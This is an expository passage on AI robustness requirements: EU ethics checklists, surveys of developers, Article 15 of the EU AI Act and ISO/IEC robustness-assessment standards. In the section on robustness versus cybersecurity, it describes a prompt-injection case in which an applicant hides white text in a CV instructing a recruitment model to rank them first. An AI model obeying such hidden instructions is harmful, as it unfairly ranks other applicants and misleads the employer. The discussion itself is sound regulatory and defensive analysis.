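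The hardest of the three questions is about low confidence. Suppose the car ignores any reading with a confidence below 80% and uses the speed limit stored in its map. To justify that threshold, the team needs evidence that confidence falls when accuracy does, which did not happen with the small classifier in heavy rain. A higher threshold lets fewer misreadings through, but the car then relies on an old map or alerts the driver more often. The classifier team can't set the threshold alone, because someone responsible for the whole car has to judge how many alerts a driver will tolerate before ignoring them.

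### Two adaptations for working teams

PANELFIT's *Checklist* has 31 items on technical robustness and safety, adapted from the 2019 guidelines. Each is a statement about "the controller", which in EU data protection law is the party that decides why and how to process personal data. This makes it clear who is responsible for each item, at least at the level of an organisation. PANELFIT also refers readers to official guidance on data protection impact assessments, which the law requires when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. A controller that has to write such an assessment can include its robustness findings in it.

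Because PANELFIT worked from the earlier text, its checklist includes several demands that are missing from ALTAI or weaker there. The controller should verify how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments, which is the closest any of these lists comes to a direct test of narrow robustness. The controller should also decide what level of accuracy the use case requires, find a way to measure whether the system makes an unacceptable number of wrong predictions, and define thresholds that trigger the fallback plan. When the group made its list easier to complete in 2020, it seems to have lost some of the most useful questions.

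A drawback of the link to data protection is that the data controller may not have the robustness test results, or there may be no controller. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may be the controller of its patients' data, but the supplier ran the tests and has the results. The hospital can tick the robustness items only if its contract gives it access to those results. A road-sign reader that stores no personal data may not have a controller.

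The SHERPA project, also funded by the EU, linked the requirements to the steps developers follow. In *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*, Brey, Lundgren and colleagues used CRISP-DM, a widely used process for data projects with six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. They narrowed an initial pool of more than 70 sets of guidelines to 25. The project's full report, *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS* (2019), describes workshops and three rounds of stakeholder comments.

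In the table of phases, resilience to attack applies to all six. Accuracy and reliability begin with data understanding, and the fallback plan comes up in business understanding and again from modelling onwards. Raising fallback early is useful because a team that first thinks about it during evaluation may find that the car has no spare source of speed limits, which it could have budgeted for during business understanding. The table includes deployment among the phases for fallback, but the detailed requirement omits it. The table is the better guide, because deployment is when a fallback plan first has to work with real operators.

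SHERPA also has a rule for stopping a project, which ALTAI lacks. At the start of a project, the team compares its business objectives with the ethical requirements. If they are compatible, the team continues. If changing the objectives would make them compatible, the team changes the objectives. If they are inherently incompatible, the team ends the project, and if the matter is unclear, it proceeds with caution and continues to monitor the situation. The same four outcomes apply in later phases.

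The individual robustness requirements are much less detailed. The instruction for accuracy, reliability and effectiveness is only to "assess and ensure" them, with no level or method given. For Agile, in which developers work in short repeated cycles, SHERPA provides only brief advice on each phase. Brey and colleagues concede that their guidelines suit ethics officers and managers, and that system developers may not be able to use them directly without further training and assigned roles. The adaptation therefore specifies when to consider robustness, but developers still have to work out what to test.

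### Ten developers on a Parkinson's project

AI-PROGNOSIS, an EU-funded research project, did a similar exercise with an actual system. Its teams are building models that use health records and data from everyday devices to estimate a person's risk of Parkinson's disease and predict how the disease will progress and respond to medication. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (2026) describes how the teams assigned ALTAI's seven requirements to six stages of work. Five stages run in order: specifying the system, preparing the data, building the models, designing the interface and validating the results externally. The sixth, governance, applies to all five.

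The teams worked on robustness at several of these stages. During design, they defined fallback mechanisms. During model development, they ran stress tests and used the software libraries Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans to see how the models responded to plausible perturbations. During external validation, they examined performance across populations and settings. They also held workshops in which stakeholders helped set performance thresholds, a decision that ALTAI leaves entirely open.

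The project then asked ten of its AI developers and data scientists, from five partner institutions, to rate the importance of ALTAI's 19 subgroups as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). They gave a zero to any subgroup they considered unrelated to the project, and the researchers left zeros out of the averages. The researchers then multiplied the averages by 10/3 to get scores out of ten. The results for the four robustness subgroups were as follows.

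| Subgroup | Score out of 10 | On the original scale of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Reliability, fallback plans and reproducibility | Between 7.1 and 8.4 | Between 2.1 and 2.5 |
| Resilience to attack and security | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| General safety | Between 5.0 and 5.8 | Between 1.5 and 1.7 |

Accuracy ranked first among the 19 subgroups. General safety was near the bottom, above only traceability and the three subgroups on work, society and the environment. The scores out of ten look better than they are because they leave out zeros, the rating for "irrelevant". The lowest rating that counted was therefore 3.3, and a score of 5.0 is halfway between low and medium importance. A subgroup could also score well even if half the team thought it irrelevant.

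With ten respondents, the score changes by a third of a point if one person moves a rating by one step. Three such changes could close the gap between resilience to attack and general safety, so the order of those two means little. Closing the gap between accuracy and general safety would take at least eight, which is harder to attribute to chance. The broader ranking is less reliable. In a preprint of the same article, Saad, Dias and colleagues (2025) put bias mitigation and stakeholder participation among the highest-rated subgroups, but in the published version both are in the second tier.

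The ten respondents were directly responsible for the technical work, so the survey is a reasonable guide to what this team cared about. It can't show what clinical developers in general think, a limitation acknowledged in the published article, and it included no patients, carers or clinicians. It also measured opinions about importance, not how robust the models are. The low rating for general safety still deserves attention because that subgroup includes defining risk levels and deciding when a changed system needs a new review. A project manager who saw this result could check whether anyone had taken on those tasks.

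### Completing the list without changing the system

An obvious objection to a checklist is that a team can complete it without changing the system. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) comes close to demonstrating this. It answers ALTAI on behalf of a fictional Company X for a driver-assistance system called SMIRK. According to the answers, Company X "set up a process" for repeating the assessment. The paper's aim was to test whether the questions suit driver assistance, and it concludes that they largely do. But the exercise also shows that someone can write plausible answers for an organisation that has not done the work.

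The recent study *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* adds to the doubts. In the industrial case it describes, the online tool gave lower scores for human oversight and societal well-being but no recommendations for improving either.

The most careful test of ALTAI so far comes from Norway. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, which Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud presented at a workshop in August 2026, examines a system that recommends products on a website for second-hand goods. The website's operator had bought the system from a supplier. The three researchers each completed ALTAI separately, and two senior employees of the operator completed it together. One researcher's answers produced a transparency score of zero, the other two researchers' answers produced scores of around 3, and the operator's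 produced about 4. The respondents disagreed less about technical robustness, where scores were generally low.

That agreement is weaker evidence of a fragile system than it looks, because neither the researchers nor the operator had the supplier's test results. The tool has no "don't know" option, so they had to guess, and the low scores may largely reflect missing documents. The resulting advice was also of little help. One recommendation, to put in place measures for the system's "integrity, robustness and overall security", restated one of ALTAI's own questions as an instruction. The operator found the exercise very thorough but "very little useful" for evaluating the product.

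Defenders of checklists can reply that the benefit lies in the discussion and the record it leaves. There is evidence that the discussion helps. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026) reviews the use of ALTAI in SHAPES, a project that tested technology for healthcare and ageing. The questions led organisations to spell out responsibilities and safeguards that they had often never written down, and helped health professionals and project managers join the discussion. AI-PROGNOSIS reports that ALTAI prompted early discussion of fallback mechanisms. Tokas and colleagues also found the process useful for revealing concerns, despite the scores. However, all of this evidence comes from teams' descriptions of their own discussions, not from measurements of a system before and after the assessment.

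The claim about records is weaker, because ALTAI requires little documentation. A team can answer yes without recording a reason, and Tokas and colleagues found that the online tool offers little support for documenting the assumptions behind an answer. In AI-PROGNOSIS, the team's numerical checks at each stage came from the project's practical demands; ALTAI did not prescribe them. A team that wants the benefit ALTAI's defenders describe has to keep its own records.

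On balance, the objection holds for the list as most people would fill it in, with a column of yeses, unless the team adds evidence, an owner and a threshold to each answer, in which case the reply holds. These additions also help when a system keeps changing after it is assessed, a problem the SHAPES teams ran into. Nobody can tell from an old yes whether it is out of date. If the sign reader's file states a minimum score for every country, the team can check whether the next software update meets it, and the person named in the file has to deal with the result.

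## Article 15 of the EU AI Act: robustness as a legal duty

The ethics guidelines and the assessment list are voluntary, so a developer who answers "yes" to a question on the list doesn't have to show an outsider the evidence. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, made part of their content compulsory. Article 15, headed "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", applies to high-risk AI systems. It mainly concerns the provider, which is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

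An AI system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applications, grading students and some police work. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. An app that checks photographs for skin cancer would probably qualify as a medical device that needs such an assessment.

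The road-sign reader is mostly outside the Act, because cars belong to a group of products in Annex I to which only a few articles apply directly, and Article 15 is not one of them. The EU intends to add corresponding requirements to the laws on those products. A skin-cancer detector and a system that ranks job applicants are therefore better examples of systems that Article 15 covers.

### The five paragraphs

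Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently on all three throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not define robustness or attach a number to "appropriate". Recital 74, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

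Because Article 15 requires consistent performance, a single test before launch is not enough. A skin-cancer detector that works well in its first year but gets worse as clinics buy new cameras would not meet the requirement. The sensible reading is that performance must not fall below the appropriate level, although the literal wording would also count against a system that improves.

Unlike the assessment list, Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. A provider can therefore choose its own threshold, but it can't pick one after seeing the results so that the system passes.

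Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found it uncertain whether anyone is developing such benchmarks, or what form they would take.

Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. This partly solves a problem with the assessment list, which a hospital could not answer properly without its supplier's test results. Under the Act, the hospital receives the declared levels but not the test results.

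Paragraph 4 contains most of what the Act requires on robustness. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to this end, and may use redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. The fallback plan, which had its own heading in the ethics guidelines, is therefore optional under Article 15. Recital 75 describes one possible form, a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies or when the system is operating outside "predetermined boundaries". To build such a mechanism, a team has to know the system's domain of use and be able to detect when the system has left it.

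The last part of paragraph 4 concerns *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a recruitment system that keeps learning from hiring decisions ranks applicants with career breaks too low. Recruiters will hire fewer of them, and the system will then learn from hiring data that seem to confirm its ranking. Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any loops that remain.

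Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

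Paragraph numbers cited in older papers may not match the final Act. The draft had no paragraph on benchmarks, so resilience to errors was paragraph 3. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes it under that number, and *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which links the Act to tests for language models, also cites it as Article 15(3). The draft required systems to "be resilient" to errors and faults, which no system can be in every case. The final version is achievable, but providers now have to judge how much resilience is possible.

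### Eight requirements, mostly about AI risks

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 8 to 15 into single obligations to determine how much concerns the behaviour of a system and how much is paperwork. They used the structure of the text and words such as "shall" and "may" to find 111 candidates. They dropped permissions, duties of bodies such as the Commission, and sentences with no obligation of their own, which left 87 requirements. Four raters sorted these into requirements that address a risk specific to AI, requirements to run a process, and requirements to produce a document.

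Only 27 of the 87 requirements address an AI-specific risk, but six of the eight in Article 15 do. Of the other two, one concerns a document, almost certainly the accuracy declaration in paragraph 3, and one a process, presumably the duty to take technical and organisational measures. All 18 requirements in Article 9, by contrast, concern process. The count excludes permissions, so it leaves out the sentence on redundancy, even though redundancy is the only concrete technique in the paragraph on robustness.

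Schnitzer and colleagues also compiled 40 sources of risk from the Act's articles. Ten come from Article 15, and six of those concern attacks. The Act treats accuracy and robustness in much more general terms than, for example, data poisoning. Distribution shift is not explicitly among the risks. A provider could classify it under inconsistencies in the environment or the "unexpected situations" in Recital 75, but has to make that connection itself.

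The sorting has some weaknesses. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and none was chosen for legal expertise. They agreed least about which requirements address AI risks, with a score of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting requirements also gives equal weight to duties as unequal as declaring an accuracy figure and being as resilient as possible to every error and fault.

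### What changed from the ethics guidelines

The guidelines made "technical robustness and safety" one requirement with four parts. The Act uses accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate terms, and it moves or weakens some of what the earlier requirement covered.

| Part of the 2019 requirement | Counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Resilience to attack and security | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
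| Fallback plan and general safety | Optional redundancy in Article 15(4); risk management in Article 9 |
| Accuracy | Article 15(1), with a duty to declare it in 15(3) |
| Reliability | Consistent performance, Article 15(1) |
| Reproducibility | None in Article 15 |

The Act's meaning of robustness is closer to the engineering one, since it concerns how a system handles problems rather than everything that makes it dependable. But engineers normally count resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness, while the Act puts it under cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) assign unintentional disruptions to robustness and deliberate attacks to cybersecurity.

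Two recitals make this distinction less clear, because only one of them includes attacks in "technical robustness". In Recital 27, the EU recalls the seven non-binding principles of the 2019 guidelines and describes technical robustness and safety as including resistance to people who try to alter a system for unlawful use. Recital 75 also begins with "technical robustness", but its examples are errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, not attacks. Nolte and colleagues regard the wording of Recital 27 as a leftover from the guidelines. That seems right, because Article 15 would otherwise regulate attacks twice, under different standards.

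Other writers on the Act use "robustness" in different ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses the term under Article 15 for a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties try to bypass its safeguards, and deals with accidental causes separately. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) keeps the old heading "technical robustness and safety" for the whole article and groups attacks with data drift and component failures. Its methods include feeding a system extreme cases, monitoring for changes in the data, and causing faults in a realistic environment. These tests are useful under any heading, but a provider that reports a "robustness test" has to explain which legal duty the test supports.

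In the recruitment system, robustness problems can be hard to distinguish from cybersecurity attacks. Suppose one applicant submits a two-column CV, and the software reads straight across both columns, garbles the work history and ranks the applicant last. This is a robustness problem. Another applicant hides white text on a white background instructing the model to rank them first, which is an attack and belongs under cybersecurity. In both cases, unusual formatting has produced a wrong ranking, and a tester looking only at the output might not be able to tell which cause was responsible. Calling the second applicant an "unauthorised third party" also takes some interpretation, since the employer invited people to upload their CVs. However, the applicant had permission to submit a document but not to instruct the system, which is probably enough for the term to apply.

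The classification affects how a provider can show compliance. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, a provider that meets the essential security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. Under Recital 77, this does not affect the requirements on robustness and accuracy. The supplier of the recruitment system could use this route for hidden instructions, but would still need separate evidence of robustness to two-column CVs. The maker of the skin-cancer detector could not use the route, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

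The wording also sets different standards for the two duties. Nolte and colleagues point to the tension between the "appropriate" level of robustness in paragraph 1 and the requirement in paragraph 4 to be "as resilient as possible". Suppose the skin-cancer detector loses three percentage points on images from an unfamiliar camera, which the team considers acceptable, and six more months of work would reduce the loss to one point. The team can skip that work if an appropriate level is enough, but may have to do it if the system must be as resilient as possible. A workable reading is that the appropriate level is a minimum, beyond which the provider must still take any reasonable further measures. No court has confirmed this reading, and it leaves open how much a reasonable measure may cost.

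### Four choices behind "accurate enough"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined what a team has to decide before it can call a model's accuracy appropriate. The Commission has explained accuracy in the Act as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", which they note is different from the share of correct answers. A provider therefore has to choose how to measure that capability, and they use melanoma detection to show that each choice involves a judgement about harm.

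The team begins by choosing metrics. Accuracy alone can be misleading. One app for detecting skin cancer came with a claim of 99.8% accuracy, but if 20 people in a population of 10,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 9,980 times and also scores 99.8%, while missing every cancer. Its *recall*, the share of actual melanomas that it finds, is zero. Another measure, *precision*, is the share of a system's alarms that turn out to be melanoma. A false alarm may lead to worry and an unnecessary examination, whereas a missed melanoma may go untreated, so choosing a metric means deciding how much each error matters.

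Next, the team has to balance the metrics, because raising recall usually lowers precision. Developers often combine the two in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much recall matters relative to precision, with a higher β giving recall more weight. In an invented example, model A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, while model B has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. With β = 1, both score 0.72, although A misses 40% of melanomas and B only 10%. With β = 2, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.82. The ranking thus depends on the team's choice of β. Reporting precision and recall separately shows the trade-off, but the team then needs to set an acceptable level for each.

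The third choice concerns measurement. The test images have to represent the people and conditions the system will meet, but representing every relevant property at once is difficult. A test set can have the right share of women and of people with dark skin but include very few women with dark skin, which would hide poor performance for that group. If several pictures come from one patient, splitting them between the training and test sets can make the model look better on new patients than it is. Differences between imaging devices can also make the score misleading, so measuring accuracy overlaps with robustness here. The team also has to estimate how much the score might vary. A common method, *bootstrapping*, draws many alternative test sets from the same data and records the spread of results.

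Finally, the team sets the acceptance threshold, which depends on the system's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year and everyone else sees a general practitioner first. A system that replaces the dermatologists should perform better than they do, while one that only supports the general practitioners could be acceptable with lower performance. Comparing the system with "a human" also requires deciding whether that means an average doctor or the best one.

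The Act requires providers to record some of this in the technical documentation, where they must list and justify the metrics and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. An authority can therefore question the team's reasoning, but the Act provides no correct answer to compare it with. For robustness, a team must make the same four choices and also decide which changes in conditions to test and how large they may be.

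### What online compliance checkers cover

A small company without a legal department may turn to a free online tool to find out what the Act requires. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such tools, chosen from 45 partly by popularity. Eight were questionnaires, two were chat assistants, and two analysed technical material such as test results or model documentation. The researchers checked which of 18 articles each tool covered. They also entered six invented scenarios, including software that screens CVs, into the questionnaires and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

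Ten of the 12 tools covered the rules on which systems are high-risk, but only the two chat assistants and the two technical tools covered Article 15. None of the eight questionnaires covered it, including the European Commission's own and another that covered every article from 9 to 14.

Part of the explanation is that most questionnaires are designed to classify a system, which a few questions about its purpose and users can do, while robustness requires evidence from tests. It would be unfair to fault a classification tool for leaving those tests out, but a user who takes its report for a complete list of duties will be misled. The developer of the CV software could learn that it is high-risk without learning that it must withstand garbled layouts and hidden instructions.

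A tool that covers Article 15 may still give unreliable advice about it. The chat assistants could discuss the article, but their answers might depend on how the user phrased the question. One assistant wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the assistant ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. The technical tools used more evidence, but someone had to supply and interpret it. Tao and colleagues recommend using all of these tools for initial orientation only. They counted an article as covered without judging whether all the advice was legally correct, so the figure of four does not measure quality.

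### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the dates from which the article applies. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Many papers still give the earlier dates, including some from 2026.

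The amendment left the text of Article 15 unchanged but changed where it applies. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as requirements in the Act, including those of Article 15, so that it can limit the overlapping requirements. Parts of the article could then stop applying to some medical devices. Machinery has moved to the same group as cars, and the machinery safety law must include corresponding requirements by August 2028.

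A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that releases recruitment software in November 2027 may therefore never have to show that the software is robust, as long as the design stays the same. This could discourage the company from making the software more robust, because retraining the model on more varied CVs might count as a significant change and make the software subject to all the requirements.

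### Flexibility and uncertainty

There are good reasons why the Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness. If it allowed performance to drop by at most three percentage points under changed conditions, that might be tolerable in recruitment if a person reads every application. In a skin-cancer detector that replaces dermatologists, a three-point drop in recall means three more missed cancers for every hundred patients who have one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. A fixed list of tests would also age quickly. A list drafted ten years ago would not have included tests for hidden instructions to a language model.

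EU product law has long set the results that manufacturers must achieve and left the methods to technical standards. But according to the EU's own guide to product rules, the legal requirements should also be precise enough for authorities to assess a product when no standard exists. The Act's terms "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" barely meet that test. Tamponi and colleagues find both the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions insufficiently specified, and the harmonised standards that should fill the gap are still unfinished.

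The postponement suggests that this uncertainty causes problems. In the amending regulation, the European Union acknowledged that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Large companies can hire lawyers and run extra tests to be safe, but a small provider may spend money on the wrong tests or decide that what it has already done is appropriate. People affected by these systems also bear a risk, since a careless provider can call its system's robustness appropriate too.

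The case for flexibility is convincing for the threshold but weaker for how providers report robustness. The Act could have required every provider to state which changes it tested, over what range, and how much performance fell, without prescribing any values. Article 13 comes close by requiring providers to disclose tested levels of robustness and the circumstances that may affect them, but a provider could satisfy its wording with a vague sentence about poor lighting.

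Until there are standards, providers will have to write their own testable claims about robustness. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act into a checklist for recruitment systems based on language models, includes the question "To what numerical threshold does the appropriate level of robustness correspond?" A provider might answer that changing only a CV's layout moves an applicant by no more than two places in a list of fifty. An authority might consider that too lenient, but it would have a specific claim to test.

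## ISO and European standards: how robustness is to be measured

Lawmakers left the details of Article 15 to technical standards, which set out agreed ways of designing, testing or managing a product. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee that writes voluntary standards on AI. A European committee, JTC 21, adopts some of these and writes others for the AI Act.

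The European standards will matter more to a provider than the international documents, because some are meant to become *harmonised standards*. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. There is no harmonised standard on robustness yet, so the international documents are the most detailed guide to measuring it.

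### Performance "under any circumstances"

Part 1 of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Neural networks are models made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Part 1 mainly deals with changes in a network's input data, but according to a note, the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure.

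This definition uses robustness in the engineers' narrow sense and leaves out security and fallback plans. It is much stricter than the one NIST took from another international document, which refers only to "a variety of circumstances".

Another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, treats robustness as one part of reliability in its *quality model*, a structured list of the characteristics that make software good. The other parts of reliability are maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, according to a related specification, ISO/IEC (2024). A road-sign reader that is always running and restarts quickly after a crash has good availability and recoverability, but under this model it isn't fully reliable if it fails in fog. European standards bodies adopted the quality model unchanged in August 2024 as *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (CEN, 2024). The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC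 25059*, keeps a clause on robustness.

The performance level a system must maintain will usually be below 100%. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page in an online guide to software quality, quotes the standard as stating that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A sign-reading system that is right 94% of the time would therefore meet the definition of robustness if its accuracy stayed at 94% in all circumstances.

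Testing cannot establish that a system will work on every possible input, partly because there are too many inputs to try. In Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC (2023) gives the number of possible colour images with n pixels, at the usual 256 levels per colour, as at most 256³ⁿ. For an image of 30 by 30 pixels, that number has more than 6,500 digits. Testers can try only a negligible fraction of these images, so a system that passes every test might still fail on an untested image.

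A more basic problem is that "any circumstances" is a universal domain, which Freiesleben and Grote object to. If mud covers the camera, no engineering will keep accuracy at 94%.

ISO/IEC deals with this by tying robustness to a *domain*, the set of possible inputs that a team describes by attributes of the environment. In practice, "any circumstances" then has to mean any circumstances within the domain the team has written down. Part 2 gives the example of a system that captures faces, whose domain might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% visible. The system might also detect half-profile faces with lower accuracy, so the expected performance can vary within a domain. The attributes must be clearly defined, and the training data should represent the inputs the system will receive in use.

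### Statistics, proofs and field trials

Part 1 sorts the ways of assessing robustness into three groups.

| Method | Question it addresses | Best possible result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | How much does measured performance change when conditions change? | A measured rate, with a stated level of confidence | Gives no guarantee about untested inputs |
| Formal | Does a property hold for every input in a defined range? | A mathematical proof, or an input that breaks the property | Can be inconclusive, and is difficult for large networks |
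| Empirical | Does the system behave satisfactorily in the situations tried? | Evidence from realistic use | Depends on judgement, so others may not get the same result |

A statistical assessment needs suitable test data, a fixed version of the model, a metric and a method for deciding whether the result is good enough. The experiments with fog and foreign road signs were statistical assessments. Part 1 warns that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough "to provide any guarantees on system performance".

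Formal methods can provide guarantees, though usually narrow ones. The team writes a mathematical model of the network and the property it should have, then uses software to look for a proof. In an example from Part 2, a network has correctly classified an image as a car, and the property is that the label stays the same for every rotation of the image by up to five degrees. The software may prove this, find a rotation that changes the label, or reach no conclusion.

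Even a successful proof covers only that one photograph, not a photograph of another car. ISO/IEC calls this *local* robustness. *Global* robustness covers all possible inputs. It is easier to specify where each input has a clear meaning, as in a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, whose inputs have known valid ranges. A single pixel has no such meaning, and nobody has a formula that separates all valid photographs of cars from everything else. A proof of stability also doesn't show that the answer is right, since the software might prove that the network mistakes the car for an aeroplane at every angle.

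Empirical methods include field trials, in which people use a system in the situations it is meant for. A trial of a traffic-sign reader might reveal that drivers ignore its alerts, which a proof about pixels or a test on foggy photographs would not. But two expert observers may disagree about whether the system performed well.

ISO/IEC treats the three groups as complementary, each giving a partial indication of robustness. That seems right, though it means a provider who cites "an ISO robustness assessment" has to say which kind. Part 1 of the series is a technical report that describes methods without imposing requirements. European bodies adopted it in December 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Part 2 is a full international standard, but Europe had not adopted it when Tamponi and colleagues reviewed the series in late 2025.

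### Inside and outside the domain of use

Part 3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, is the most useful for a team that has to plan tests. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft dated 8 December 2025. Voting on the draft has closed, a stage that Serbia's standards institute dates to 28 April 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*). The final wording may still change, since ISO/IEC's online catalogue lists the standard as under development and a September 2026 listing, StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, still showed it as a draft.

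The draft divides robustness according to whether the unusual conditions fall within the system's domain of use. *In-domain robustness* concerns rare or difficult conditions that the system is supposed to handle. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, these include a cheap microphone, background voices and technical terms borrowed from English. *Out-of-domain robustness* concerns conditions outside that domain, such as a speaker of Austrian German. Users can learn from a test on Austrian German what to expect in Vienna, but the team that runs it does not promise that the system will work there.

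A change in the mix of inputs can count as out-of-domain even if each input is familiar. The draft gives the example of a recogniser intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers that ends up with 80% men. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gets 90% of men's sentences right and 96% of women's. Its accuracy is 93% with equal numbers but 91.2% with the new mix, although neither the network nor anyone's speech has changed. A team that knows the accuracy for each group can predict this drop without another test.

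ISO/IEC includes adversarial examples under in-domain robustness, whereas the AI Act places them under cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 follows the Act, and its draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, includes measures against them. A provider who uses Part 3 for its tests may therefore have to report some of the results under cybersecurity.

The boundary of the domain also affects who is at fault when a system fails. If a provider sells the recogniser to a call centre in Salzburg, it has made Austrian German part of the domain, and poor results on Austrian German are a defect. If the provider has clearly excluded it, the same results are a reason for the call centre not to buy the system. Providers therefore have an incentive to define the domain narrowly. The draft requires organisations to define and document the intended domain and its relevant attributes, so customers can at least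 see when it is very narrow.

### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

"Maintaining performance" can mean several things in practice, and the draft of Part 3 describes four properties that a team might test.

*Stability* means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way. A skin-cancer detector, for example, should give the same answer for a photograph of a mole whether the photograph is upright or upside down. For text, the draft suggests swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to a social media post, and checking that the output doesn't change. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, because such tests only compare two outputs. However, a detector that calls every mole harmless is perfectly stable, even though it misses every cancer.

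*Sensitivity* concerns how much the output or the model's confidence changes when some change is acceptable. In one of the draft's examples, a tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks the program's confidence that the text is positive. The confidence should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount. ISO/IEC has not settled on one meaning of the term. In Part 2, it is the extent to which the output varies, but in the draft of Part 3, it is the ability to keep the output within a certain range. According to a note in Part 2, a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its output when the change in the input is informative, which looks like a slip for "more likely". A team that reports "high sensitivity" should state which meaning it is using.

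*Relevance* concerns which parts of the input influence the output, and whether a person finds that acceptable. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler next to moles they find suspicious, and a skin-cancer detector has learned to rely on the ruler. It may do well on photographs from those doctors and badly on others. Analysing relevance could reveal this before anyone tests the detector at another clinic. But the analysis covers one image at a time, and a person has to interpret each result. The draft warns that generalising from these judgements amplifies the bias of whoever made them.

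*Reachability* is whether a system that takes a series of actions can get into a particular set of states. For a delivery robot, one such state might be standing in the middle of a road. Each movement could be slightly wrong but acceptable by itself, while the errors add up until the robot leaves the pavement, so the tester has to examine whole sequences of actions. There may be far too many sequences to try them all, and the draft recommends statistical methods only when the range of possible outputs is small enough and the number of sequences is large enough to cover it.

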